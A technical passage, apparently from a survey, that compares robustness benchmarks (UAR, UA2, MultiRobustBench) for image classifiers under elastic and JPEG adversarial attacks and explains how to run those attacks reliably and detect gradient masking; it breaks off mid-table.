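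$$\mathrm{mUAR}(M)=\frac16\sum_{A}\mathrm{UAR}(A,M),\qquad A\in\{L_1,\ \text{Elastic},\ \text{JPEG},\ \text{Fog},\ \text{Snow},\ \text{Gabor}\}$$

Elastic and JPEG each contribute a sixth of mUAR. Fog, snow and Gabor together contribute half, although scores on those three were highly correlated in August 2019. A defence that happens to work well against them therefore gets a bigger boost to its mUAR than one that works well against warps.

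### UA2

For the October 2023 edition, Kaufmann and colleagues dropped the comparison with trained models. Their score, UA2 (unforeseen adversarial accuracy), is the plain mean of a model's accuracy under the eight core attacks, each at one size:

$$\mathrm{UA2}(f)=\frac18\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

The eight attacks are JPEG, Elastic, Wood (a pattern of concentric rings), Glitch (horizontal bars with shifted colours), Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons), Pixel (blocks of averaged colour), Snow and Gabor. Kaufmann and colleagues define low, medium and high sizes for each, and "UA2" without a qualifier refers to the medium sizes. The attacks' random starting points barely affect UA2, whose standard deviation over five random seeds was 0.1 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.04 for an L2-trained one.

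UA2 takes much less compute to set up than mUAR, because adding an attack doesn't require training a set of reference models. It also runs each attack once per image, while UAR runs it six times. But the full UA2 benchmark uses all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, so scoring a model on it does not clearly take less compute. With the published number of steps for each attack, UA2 takes about 37 million gradient steps, counted per image, and mUAR on ImageNet-100 takes about 36 million. A tester short of compute would have to use fewer images.

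UAR, unlike UA2, compares a model's accuracy under attack with that of the best model trained on the attack. For the elastic attack at the largest 2019 size on ImageNet-100, that best model kept only 22.5% accuracy, so a model that kept 20% would be close to the best known result, even though 20% looks poor on its own. UA2 is easy to interpret as a share of images, and it doesn't depend on how well somebody trained a reference model.

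That dependence is a growing problem for UAR, because its ATA values come from one architecture per dataset and from the training methods of 2019. Kang and colleagues recommend keeping these values fixed even when the defence uses another architecture, so that all scores share a denominator. This is sensible for comparing defences, but the score then mixes robustness with general accuracy. A better classifier that kept 95% accuracy at the smallest elastic size would get 111% of the ATA there, possibly with no special resistance to warps. Tests with a stronger search than the 2019 one can make the score too low, because they reduce the new defence's accuracy while the ATA values stay the same.

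UA2's weakness is that it tests each attack at only one size. At the medium JPEG setting, Kaufmann and colleagues report 0.0% accuracy for both ConvNeXt-V2-huge, a large recent network without adversarial training, and an ordinary ResNet-50. Under the elastic attack, their accuracies are 42.5% and 4.4% respectively. The JPEG result can't show whether one of these networks is more robust than the other to a weaker attack, but the low setting might. Running all three settings takes three times as much computation and measures accuracy at three sizes instead of one.

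Neither summary score is enough for a study of these two attacks. Elastic accuracy makes up an eighth of a defence's UA2, so a 16-point gain in elastic accuracy raises UA2 by only 2 points. Separate elastic and JPEG accuracies at every tested size are more useful, and they take no extra work once the tester has run the attacks.

### What an average over attacks hides

When an attacker can try several methods on each image, the right measure is worst-case accuracy rather than an average. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack in the set.

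Accuracies for the separate attacks fix this only within limits. If a model's accuracies under K attacks are a₁ to a_K, written as fractions, its worst-case accuracy w satisfies

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k-(K-1)\Big)\ \le\ w\ \le\ \min_k a_k$$

Suppose a model keeps 60% accuracy under the elastic attack and 50% under JPEG, for a mean of 55%. Its worst-case accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly under both attacks. This is 50% if every image that survives JPEG also survives the elastic attack, 30% if the failures are independent, and 10% if the attacks have as few fooled images in common as possible. The two percentages aren't enough to tell which case applies, but a tester who saves the result for each image can count those that survive both attacks without running further attacks.

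The upper limit alone is often informative. In October 2023, the ordinarily trained ConvNeXt-V2-large had a UA2 score of 19.2, and an L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base had 22.3. But ConvNeXt-V2-large had 0% accuracy under JPEG, and the L∞-trained network had only 2.5% under Kaleidoscope, so an attacker free to choose the attack would beat either model almost every time.

### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) is the largest attempt to score defences over many attacks and sizes. It tests 16 defended CIFAR-10 models on nine types of attack at 20 sizes each, for a total of 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations. The nine types are L1, L2, L∞, elastic, L∞-JPEG, L1-JPEG, the stAdv warp, a colour-shifting attack called ReColor, and an attack with a limit on LPIPS, an estimate of how different two pictures look to people.

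Like UAR, their competitiveness ratio (CR) compares a model with others that trained on the attack. For a model h and a set K of attacks, counting each type at each size as a separate attack P, they define

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\cdot\operatorname*{mean}_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\cdot\min_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

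Here acc* is the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on P, averaged over three training runs. Unlike UAR, this score weights each of the 180 ratios equally, so large attacks matter as much as small ones. Its reference accuracy is also an average over runs, whereas the ATA used in UAR is the best result from several models.

The model with the best average score, 67.76, was trained on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together. The best worst-case score was 3.30. The two models with the best worst-case scores were trained on LPIPS attacks and were among the least accurate of the 16 on clean images.

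Dai and colleagues conclude that every model does worse than random guessing in the worst case. The scores support this, since a ratio of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, while random guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time. A classifier that gave every image the same label would also be right 10% of the time under any attack, and would top the worst-case table if the rules didn't require nonzero gradients. When accuracies are this low, a worst-case ranking is of little help in choosing between defences, though it clearly shows that none of them is safe.

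Even this score is milder than worst-case accuracy in the sense used above. Dai and colleagues compute the accuracy under each attack over all test images, then take the lowest ratio. An attacker who chose the best attack separately for each image would do at least as well, and probably better.

A model can rank high on the overall average without being the best at resisting warps. Across the 16 defences, the elastic and stAdv attacks were generally the hardest to resist. The best elastic score was 38.48, from the model ranked seventh overall, so the top three models ranked highest because of their scores on other attacks. The mix of attacks makes this more likely, since three of the nine types limit a pixel norm and only two move pixels around.

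In a separate experiment with LPIPS-trained models, the average score generally rose during training while the worst-case score fell. Dai and colleagues looked at each attack type separately and found that the worst-case score fell only for the elastic attack. Anyone who used the average score to decide when to stop training would have chosen a model more vulnerable to the strongest warps.

For that experiment and some others, they saved time by using weaker norm attacks than on the leaderboard, and they warn that the scores are not directly comparable. They still describe one of these scores, 69.14 for a model trained with extra synthetic images, as the best when compared with the leaderboard. The model may well be better, but part of the gap over 67.76 could come from the weaker attacks.

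Their stability constant (SC) measures how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. It is the largest value of

$$\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}$$

over pairs in which the defender trained on P₁ and the strengths s differ by at most three percentage points. The strength of an attack is the error rate of a ResNet-18 that trained on it. A low value is good, because a model that withstands L2 changes of size 0.50 shouldn't collapse at 0.51.

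The idea is sound, but the formula is unreliable when the two attack strengths it compares are nearly equal. The model at the top of the worst-case table has an SC of 4,947. Accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points, so the two strengths behind that figure can't differ by more than about 0.02 points. Differences that small are likely to be noise from training the reference models, and dividing by them can produce almost any large number. Taking the maximum also tends to favour defenders who trained on few attacks, since they have fewer pairs to compare. A plot of accuracy against attack size would show the same collapse more reliably.

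Dai and colleagues say the main limitation of their benchmark is running time. The benchmark covers only CIFAR-10, and they think testing large networks and ImageNet in the same way would take too much compute.

### Whether people still recognise the images

All these scores assume that the original label is still correct for the attacked picture. Kaufmann and colleagues checked this in October 2023 for the medium sizes of their eight core attacks. They hired raters through Surge AI, a data-labelling platform, and paid them five cents an image. The raters spent about four seconds on each, so they earned roughly $45 an hour.

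Each rater saw an image with a list of labels, one of which was correct, and had to choose. They could look up unfamiliar labels in an image search. They could also mark a picture as too corrupted to label, though the instructions asked them to avoid this unless necessary. Four people rated each image and the majority decided. The results include:

| Images | Correct | Corrupted or ambiguous | Remainder |
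|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.4% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Elastic | 92.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| JPEG | 93.4% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Glitch (the lowest of the eight) | 80.2% | 16.0% | 3.8% |

The last column is the remainder after the other two, presumably images for which the majority chose a wrong label. At the medium sizes, people label more than nine in ten elastic and JPEG images correctly, while the same JPEG setting reduces an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to zero. Most of the classifier's failures are therefore on images whose content is still recognisable.

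Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Raters marked clean images as corrupted or ambiguous seven times as often as JPEG images. The JPEG attack can't have made the pictures clearer, so something else must have differed between the groups, perhaps the choice of images or the raters. The results also don't include sample sizes, but every percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which would fit 500 images per group. With groups of that size, and if they were independent, the two-point gap between clean and JPEG images would be within the range of chance, and the 3.4-point gap for elastic images would be slightly outside it.

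The comparison with classifiers is also uneven, because the raters chose from a list drawn from a subset of ImageNet (200 classes according to the results table, 100 according to the task description), while the classifiers chose among 1,000. People would probably have made more mistakes with the full set of labels, on both clean and attacked images. Still, the gap is so large that Kaufmann and colleagues are surely right to conclude that models have room to improve before they match people.

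The raters weren't asked whether a picture looked altered, so the study cannot show that the attacks are hard to notice. An elastic attack can visibly bend a picture of a dog and leave the dog easy to recognise. The study also didn't cover the high 2023 sizes, which are twice the medium ones for both attacks, or any of the 2019 sizes. A tester who reports results at larger sizes can check whether people still recognise the pictures by showing them a few hundred attacked images, ideally ones optimised against the defence under test.

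## Running the attacks at full strength

The accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on the model's true accuracy against that attack. If the search finds no change that fools the model, the tester counts the image as correctly classified, even though a better search might have found one. A badly run elastic or JPEG attack therefore makes a defence look more robust than it is, and the tester can't detect this from the score alone.

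### The procedure

For either attack, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Compute gradients through the whole defence, including any step that cleans, resizes or compresses the image before classification. Gradients from the classifier alone describe a different model from the one under test.
2. Start each search from a random point within the size limit. The unaltered image can be a bad starting point, as it is for a JPEG attack whose coefficients all begin at whole numbers.
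3. Take more steps than the attack took in training, because adversarial training can produce a model that defeats short searches and fails against longer ones.
4. Try several step sizes on a few hundred images and keep the one that gives the lowest accuracy.
5. Try several losses, both untargeted and targeted.
6. Check the model's answer at every step and keep the most damaging image, which may not be the last one.
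7. Repeat the search with several random seeds, and count an image as correct only if the model gets it right in every run.

Steps 6 and 7 need changes when the defence itself is random.

In 2019, Kang and colleagues used targeted searches, each aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label. This weakens the attack, because any wrong label would lower the model's accuracy. For example, a small change to an image of an espresso maker may be enough for the model to label it "coffeepot", but the search may be pushing it towards "sea snake" instead. Calculating a UAR still requires this search, because the published ATA values come from it, but a tester can also report results from a stronger one.

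In the October 2023 edition, Kaufmann and colleagues give a formula in which the attacker minimises the loss for the correct label, which would make the model more accurate. They presumably meant the attacker to maximise that loss, or to minimise the loss for a wrong label.

### Published settings

The October 2023 edition fixes the number and length of the steps for each attack:

| Attack and dataset | Steps | Step size | Steps × step size | Medium limit | High limit |
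|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic, ImageNet | 100 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Elastic, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.006 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| JPEG, ImageNet | 80 | 0.0024 | 0.19 | 0.012 (3/255) | 0.024 (6/255) |
| JPEG, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.0024 | 0.12 | 0.012 (3/255) | 0.024 (6/255) |

The fourth column gives the greatest distance a search can travel. For JPEG, this is well beyond the limit, but for the elastic attack it may be too short. If the elastic step size and limit are in the same unit, a search on ImageNet can cover only 60% of the distance from the unwarped image to the high limit, and a search on CIFAR-10 cannot reach even the medium limit. Kaufmann and colleagues ran extensive sweeps to find the most effective step sizes, so the units may differ, or the random starts may already be far from the unwarped image. The elastic step size is still the first setting to retest, for example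 at 0.01 and 0.03.

The JPEG attack has the opposite problem at the low limit of 1/255, where a single step covers 61% of ε and the search may keep overshooting. The 2019 rule avoids this by setting the step size to ε/√steps. With 200 steps, each one is 7% of ε, whatever the value of ε, and together they add up to 14 times ε.

### What the published checks can detect

In the second edition, Kang and colleagues repeated their ImageNet-100 evaluation with 50 steps instead of 200 and found only minor changes. A different search might still have strengthened the attacks more than the extra 150 steps did. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that the loss under ordinary PGD levels off after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, and that such small steps don't give better results. They conclude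 that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

Their alternative, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size as it runs, so the tester chooses only the total number of steps. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them at a checkpoint if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled. After each halving, it returns to the best point found. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

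Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist L∞ changes. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the best single PGD version left an average accuracy of 54.84% and APGD left 54.00%. Switching APGD to a different loss lowered the average to 48.53%. For those models, the loss mattered much more than the step rule, so a tester with little computing time should try a second loss before adding steps.

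Kaufmann and colleagues found that the standard deviation in UA2 between seeds was at most 0.1 points, but with 50,000 images, the average can be stable even when results on individual images vary a lot between seeds. Suppose an attack fails half the time on each of 20% of the images and always succeeds on the rest. Every run then gives an accuracy of about 10%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, but an attacker who tries five seeds on each image would reduce the accuracy to 0.6%. To detect this, the tester has to compare the results image by image.

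### Random search and borrowed attacks

A weak attack can make a defended model look much more robust than it is. When Kaufmann and colleagues compared random search with gradient search on the defended model, random search left UA2 about ten times as high. It probably also took more computing time, since it used 1,000 forward passes per image. The eight core attacks average 92.5 gradient steps on ImageNet, which is equivalent to about 280 forward passes if a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes.

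A rough calculation shows why random search does so badly. Treat the loss as a linear function of d attack variables with gradient g, and let the attacker change each variable by up to ε. Following the sign of every entry in the gradient changes the loss by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm. Random signs change it by an amount with standard deviation ε‖g‖₂, and the best of 1,000 tries is typically 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the entries of g follow a bell curve, the gradient search gains more by a factor of

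$$\frac{\varepsilon\|g\|_1}{3.2\,\varepsilon\|g\|_2}\approx\frac{\sqrt{2d/\pi}}{3.2}$$

For the 75,264 JPEG coefficients of an ImageNet image, this is about 68. A million random tries would raise the 3.2 only to 4.9. A real loss is not linear, but the calculation shows why more random tries help little with so many variables.

The other substitute is a transfer attack, in which the tester optimises the images against one model and shows them to another. Kaufmann and colleagues did this with 1,000 images and four networks. Each cell gives accuracy under the JPEG attack, then under the elastic attack:

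| Images optimised against | ResNet-50 | ViT-small | ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | Swin-small, L∞-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 / 22.2 | 75.0 / 62.7 | 77.1 / 69.0 | 70.9 / 56.7 |
| ViT-small | 70.1 / 53.1 | 0 / 8.2 | 78.6 / 68.5 | 70.9 / 57.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 68.3 / 51.0 | 75.0 / 60.0 | 0 / 23.2 | 71.2 / 56.1 |
| Swin-small, L∞-trained | 61.8 / 42.5 | 70.6 / 51.4 | 75.7 / 64.7 | 42.0 / 17.9 |
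| No model (random) | 74.3 / 62.8 | 78.0 / 70.2 | 82.2 / 75.2 | 71.6 / 62.0 |

A direct JPEG attack reduces the L∞-trained Swin's accuracy from 71.1% on clean images to 42.0%. Transferred JPEG images barely affect it, so a tester who used only those would conclude that the model is almost immune to JPEG attacks. The overestimate is far larger for the ordinary ConvNeXt, whose accuracy is at least 75.7% under transferred JPEG images and zero under direct attack.

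Transferred images are still useful for checking the direct attack. The direct attack is far stronger than any transferred one in all eight comparisons, so if a defence does worse on transferred images, something is wrong with the direct attack. An adversarially trained model is the best source of these images, because those optimised against Swin did the most damage to each of the other three networks.

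### The DINOv2 case

DINOv2 is an image network pretrained on a very large collection of unlabelled pictures. Its largest tested version had the best UA2 in October 2023, at 27.7. It also kept some accuracy against L∞ changes, which is unusual for a network without adversarial training, so Kaufmann and colleagues tested it again with parts of AutoAttack.

AutoAttack is the standard ensemble that Croce and Hein built from four attacks that need no tuning. They ran it on more than 50 published models and lowered the accuracy of 13 by more than 10%. Kaufmann and colleagues used two of its components. APGD-CE is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and APGD-T is a targeted version that in AutoAttack tries nine wrong labels for each image. On ImageNet, they found:

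| Model and attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large, PGD | 16.7% | 15.3% | 14.4% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, APGD-CE | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, APGD-CE and APGD-T | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞-trained ResNet-50, PGD | 46.8% | 38.9% | 23.9% |
| L∞-trained ResNet-50, APGD-CE and APGD-T | 43.6% | 33.8% | 18.4% |

The first row should make a tester suspicious, because quadrupling ε roughly halved the ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD but lowered DINOv2's by only 2.3 points. PGD probably got stuck on about 15% of the images, where a larger ε could not help, although real robustness at 2/255 with almost no further loss at 8/255 is possible in principle.

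On the 100-class version of ImageNet, the weak attack reversed the ranking of the two models. At 8/255, PGD left DINOv2 with 37.7% accuracy and the ResNet-50 with 15.7%. The stronger attacks reduced DINOv2 to 0.0% and the ResNet-50 to 13.6%.

The choice of loss may be part of the reason. A network computes a raw score, or logit, for every label and converts these scores into probabilities. Suppose the correct label has a logit of 40 and its nearest rival has 10. The rival's probability is then about e⁻³⁰, or 10⁻¹³. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks in proportion to that probability, and rounding can turn it into exactly zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient entries were nearly all zero. Dividing its logits by a constant, which doesn't change the order of the labels, made PGD effective again.

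Their own loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), doesn't depend on the scale of the logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the correct label's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, DLR is −30/35, or −0.86, and dividing every logit by ten doesn't change it. DLR becomes positive when the model gives a wrong answer.

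Vanishing gradients cannot fully explain the DINOv2 result, because APGD-CE also uses cross-entropy and still lowered accuracy to 0.8% at 4/255. On the 100-class task, APGD-CE left accuracy at 17.3% at the same perturbation size, and only adding the targeted search reduced it to zero. So both the step rule and the loss seem to have contributed.

Kaufmann and colleagues retested DINOv2 only on pixel changes. Its published accuracies of 14.3% under the JPEG attack and 42.6% under the elastic attack come from plain PGD, and nobody appears to have published a retest of either. Both are upper bounds on the true accuracy. The JPEG figure looks more doubtful because it is close to DINOv2's 15.3% accuracy under L∞ changes, which was also measured with plain PGD and proved too high. If the true JPEG accuracy is zero, DINOv2's UA2 falls to 25.9, just above the 25.8 of an L∞-trained ViT-base. The elastic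 figure is harder to judge because ConvNeXt-V2-huge has almost the same elastic accuracy, 42.5%, and there is less reason to suspect its gradients, since plain PGD reduced its L∞ accuracy to zero.

### Gradient masking

Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking. The model's gradients mislead the search, so the model seems more robust than it is. A defender can cause it by accident, and nobody designed DINOv2 to resist attacks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook account, distinguishes three kinds of defence that produce it:

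- Defences with shattered gradients include a step that has no usable slope, such as the rounding in JPEG compression.
- Defences with stochastic gradients change the image or the network at random, so the gradient differs each time the tester computes it.
- Defences with exploding or vanishing gradients pass the image through a network many times, and the gradient grows or shrinks with each pass.

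Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed an attack technique for each kind. They examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year, and broke six completely and one partially. For shattered gradients, the attacker uses BPDA, which means running the defence unchanged on the image but replacing the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The straight-through estimator is a simple example.

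After that, defenders began to test their work with adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen more defences whose developers had tried to run such tests. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, which is compatible with that conclusion.

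Checklists have the same limits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a widely used one but warns that a useless defence could satisfy every item and that some of the strongest defences fail some items. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) applies the list to its own defence, including whether the attacks have converged and whether they beat black-box and brute-force search. A tester can apply both checks unchanged to elastic and JPEG attacks.

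### Random defences

If a defence makes random choices, the attacker should average the gradient over several of them. Let A be the elastic or JPEG transform with variables δ, P a random cleaning step with random draw r, and f the classifier. With N draws, the attacker uses

$$\hat g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_{\delta}\,L\Big(f\big(P(A(x,\delta),\,r_i)\big),\,y\Big)$$

Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step when they test randomised defences. Averaging N gradients divides the noise by the square root of N, so 20 gradients reduce it to 22% of its original level. For the 100-step elastic attack, this requires 2,000 gradient computations per image.

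The usual rule of keeping the worst result can be unfair to a randomised defence. Suppose a defence misclassifies an unaltered picture 2% of the time. If the tester runs it 50 times and counts any error as a success for the attacker, the attacker has a 64% chance of success without changing the picture. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) avoids this by fixing the set of random draws for each attack. A tester can then score the finished images on fresh draws, so that the result doesn't depend on the draws used in the search.

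The same work reports that accuracy differs little between 100 and 1,000 PGD steps, and between single and repeated runs, and takes this as evidence that its defence doesn't mask gradients. These checks are worth running but cannot support that conclusion, because if the gradient is zero, accuracy will also be the same after 1,000 steps as after 100.

### Defences that clean the image

Purifiers often combine all three kinds of masking. Those based on diffusion models (image generators that remove noise in stages) pass the picture through a large network many times and add random noise along the way. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) names memory use and results that vary with the random noise as the main obstacles to testing them. Computing an exact gradient requires the intermediate results of every stage, but checkpointing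 saves memory by storing only some of them and recomputing the rest.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) shows a thorough version of such a test, on purifiers that clean web pages for AI agents. The attack computes exact gradients through every stage and uses an approximation only for JPEG compression. The steps are ε/8 long for the first 40 iterations and ε/16 after that. Three checks follow:

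- On 20 pages, the evaluators continued the search to 180 iterations and added a separate APGD run. Accuracy fell by another 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 for another, with an interval of 2.5 to 30 points for the larger drop. A search that is long enough for one defence may therefore be too short for another.
- They scored the attacked pages again with 32 fresh random draws, and the accuracies stayed within 2.6 points.
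- On 10 pages, they raised ε from 8/255 to 128/255, and the two purifiers' accuracies fell to 30% and 35%.

In the last check, the 128/255 limit lets an attacker turn every pixel the same mid-grey, so a perfect attack would leave accuracy no higher than guessing without seeing the page. The remaining 30% and 35% accuracy could come from guessing if the agent has only a few options. Otherwise, the search was still missing successful attacks.

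Both attacks can erase a picture if ε is large enough, so a tester can check an attack by running it at that size. An elastic attack with ε of about 112 pixels can stretch the central pixel of a 224-by-224 picture over everything except a strip near the border. A JPEG attack with ε of about 100 steps of the standard JPEG quantisation table can cancel every frequency coefficient and leave a plain grey image. If a classifier with 1,000 labels keeps much more than 0.1% accuracy at these sizes, something is wrong with the attack's search or its settings.

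Approximate gradients sometimes make a stronger attack than exact ones. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests purifiers that compress and rebuild the image with a neural network. One of them, Hyperprior, does well when the attacker uses gradients computed through it but fails under black-box attacks and approximate gradients, which is clear evidence of gradient masking. Another, CRDR, holds up against all of these attacks. Exact gradients are the best or nearly the best way to attack it, but at an ε of 16/255, gradients from a stand-in network sometimes do more damage. A tester should run attacks with both exact and approximate gradients and keep the worse result for each image.

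Images optimised against one purifier can also be tried on another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that purifiers with quite different designs share weaknesses, so attacks transfer between them. Its attack takes 2.3 minutes per image, or about 38 hours for 1,000 images and 80 days for ImageNet's validation set of 50,000. Tests of purifiers on elastic and JPEG attacks will therefore usually have to use small samples.

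Some cleaning steps are much easier to handle. In *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022), the attacker backpropagates through Shin and Song's differentiable JPEG to get past defences that compress or smooth the image first. Accuracy fell to zero for all the weakly defended models there. The JPEG attack also needs to backpropagate through any defence that compresses its input, so the gradient must pass through JPEG twice, once in the attack and once in the defence.

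### An AutoAttack for warps and JPEG coefficients

AutoAttack covers only changes with a limited pixel norm. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent for elastic or JPEG attacks, though much of one would be easy to build. For a fixed picture x, f(A(x, δ)) is a classifier whose input is δ. In the 2019 versions of both attacks, δ is limited to an L∞ ball, so APGD can search it with either of its usual losses. This works only if the tester removes any code that forces δ into the range of pixel values, because displacements and coefficient changes can be negative.

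AutoAttack's other two components would take more work to adapt. FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels and treats that boundary as locally flat, which may be a poor approximation for warps of several pixels. Square Attack uses no gradients and changes square patches of pixels at random. A version for warps could shift whole patches of the displacement field, because the smoothing leaves large uniform patches mostly intact. A version for JPEG could change one frequency in many neighbouring blocks at once. Searches without gradients can expose masking that every gradient search would miss.

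The new ensemble would also need calibration on a range of defended models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a way to choose an ensemble's members automatically from a pool, but its pool consists of AutoAttack's components. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues point out that AutoAttack does not show how close it has come to the worst case. For each of four pixel norms, they run a large pool of attacks and keep the smallest successful change to each image. The resulting curve of accuracy against size of change, which they call the attack frontier, gives a reference for judging smaller ensembles.

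A tester can already build a small frontier for the elastic attack from PGD, APGD with both losses, several targeted searches, uniform shifts as starting points, and transferred images. If each addition lowers the accuracy less than the one before, and the last few barely change it, the estimate is probably close to the lowest accuracy these methods can reach together. A new kind of search could still lower it, so the estimate remains an upper bound on robust accuracy.

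### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy barely falls as ε grows several-fold | The search is stuck, perhaps on vanishing gradients | Run APGD with the DLR loss and with several target labels |
| Accuracy stays well above guessing at a size that can erase the picture | Failed search, or ε in the wrong unit | Look at the attacked images and measure how far the variables moved |
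| Random or transferred images do more damage than a direct attack | Gradient masking | Approximate the suspect step, and include the stronger images in the score |
| More steps change nothing, but a new loss or step size lowers accuracy | The search has settled on a poor solution | Repeat the sweep, and start some elastic runs from uniform shifts |
| Elastic variables never come near their limit | Steps too short | Compare ε with the number of steps times the step size |
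| JPEG gradients are almost all zero at the start | Coefficients at whole numbers, where cubic rounding has no slope | Use a random start or the straight-through estimator |
| Average accuracy is steady, but each seed fools different images | Success depends on the starting point | Count the images that survive every seed |
| A random defence fails more often the more times it sees the same clean image | Chance errors | Fix the random draws during the search and score on fresh ones |
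| A stand-in network gives better gradients than the purifier itself | Unstable gradients through many stages | Run both attacks and keep the worse result for each image |

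## How norm-trained models fare against the two attacks

Training a classifier against norm-bounded changes usually gives it some resistance to the elastic and JPEG attacks, but the amount varies. In the October 2023 edition of the benchmark, L2 training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 39.7% under the JPEG attack, but only from 4.4% to 11.9% under the elastic attack. Results from 2019 are partly consistent with this, and also show that training harder against one kind of attack can make a model worse against others.

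### The transfer study of May 2019

Kang and colleagues' transfer study used five types of attack at six or seven sizes each, 32 attacks in all. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100 against each type over its range of sizes, then tested every model against every attack. Earlier comparisons had used one size per attack and smaller images.

Different types of attack have no common scale of size, so an L∞ size of 8 has no exact L2 equivalent. Kang and colleagues therefore looked for conclusions that would hold however a reader matched the sizes. They paired models trained on L2 changes of 300, 600, 1,200, 2,400 and 4,800 with models trained on L∞ changes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. In each pair, the L2-trained model was slightly less accurate under L∞ attacks and more accurate under all the others, including elastic and JPEG. These pairs cover every L∞ size at which L∞ training helped. Against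 the stronger half of the attacks, the model trained on L2 changes of 4,800 did about as well as the best L∞-trained model for each attack, or better.

Geometry partly explains this result. Changing every value by 1 gives an L2 norm of about 388, so the L2 ball of size 300 contains every change that moves each value by at most 0.77, about three-quarters of the paired L∞ size of 1. The L∞ ball of size 1 contains no L2 ball larger than size 1, because a larger L2 change could fall entirely on one value. A model that resisted every L2 change of size 300 would therefore resist most L∞ attacks of size 1, but perfect L∞ robustness at that size would guarantee almost nothing about L2 robustness. Real models resist only some of the changes they trained on, so the geometry makes the result unsurprising but doesn't prove it.

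Elastic training transferred badly. At sizes of 4 and above, it lowered accuracy under every other attack. The loss appeared across the whole range of sizes, so the way Kang and colleagues matched them can't explain it. Norm training is therefore not the only kind that produces narrow robustness. Replacing L∞ training with elastic training would make a classifier more resistant to large warps but less resistant to pixel changes.

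### More L∞ training, less resistance to other attacks

The second edition covers 48 models and uses mUAR, the average relative accuracy (UAR) over six held-out attacks. As Kang and colleagues raised the L∞ training size from 4 to 32, UAR against L∞ rose from 72.1 to 88.1, with a peak of 89.1 at size 16. Over the same range, mUAR fell from 42.3 to 31.8. A defender who looked only at L∞ results would have chosen the model trained at 32 over the one trained at 4, despite its lower average accuracy against the held-out attacks.

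L∞ training still helped at every one of these sizes, since an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 14.0. The best L2-trained model reached 50.7.

Training on large changes lowers accuracy on unattacked images, which probably explains some of the decline. UAR gives most weight to the weakest attacks, and a model's accuracy under those can hardly exceed its accuracy on unattacked images. The decline can also be specific to an attack. In the August 2019 edition, Kang and colleagues show that accuracy under the L1 attack rises with small amounts of L∞ training and falls with larger amounts.

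The mUAR figures can't show how much of the fall is due to the elastic or JPEG attack, because the other four attacks make up two-thirds of the average. The best evidence for that is the October 2023 edition, which gives a separate accuracy for each attack.

### The ResNet-50 comparison of October 2023

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three ResNet-50s on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. One was trained normally, one on L∞ changes of 8/255, and one on L2 changes of size 5. Both sizes are for colour values between 0 and 1. The attacks below are at their medium sizes, and the last column is the L2-trained model's accuracy minus the L∞-trained model's.

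| Test | Ordinary | L∞-trained | L2-trained | L2 minus L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | +1.6 |
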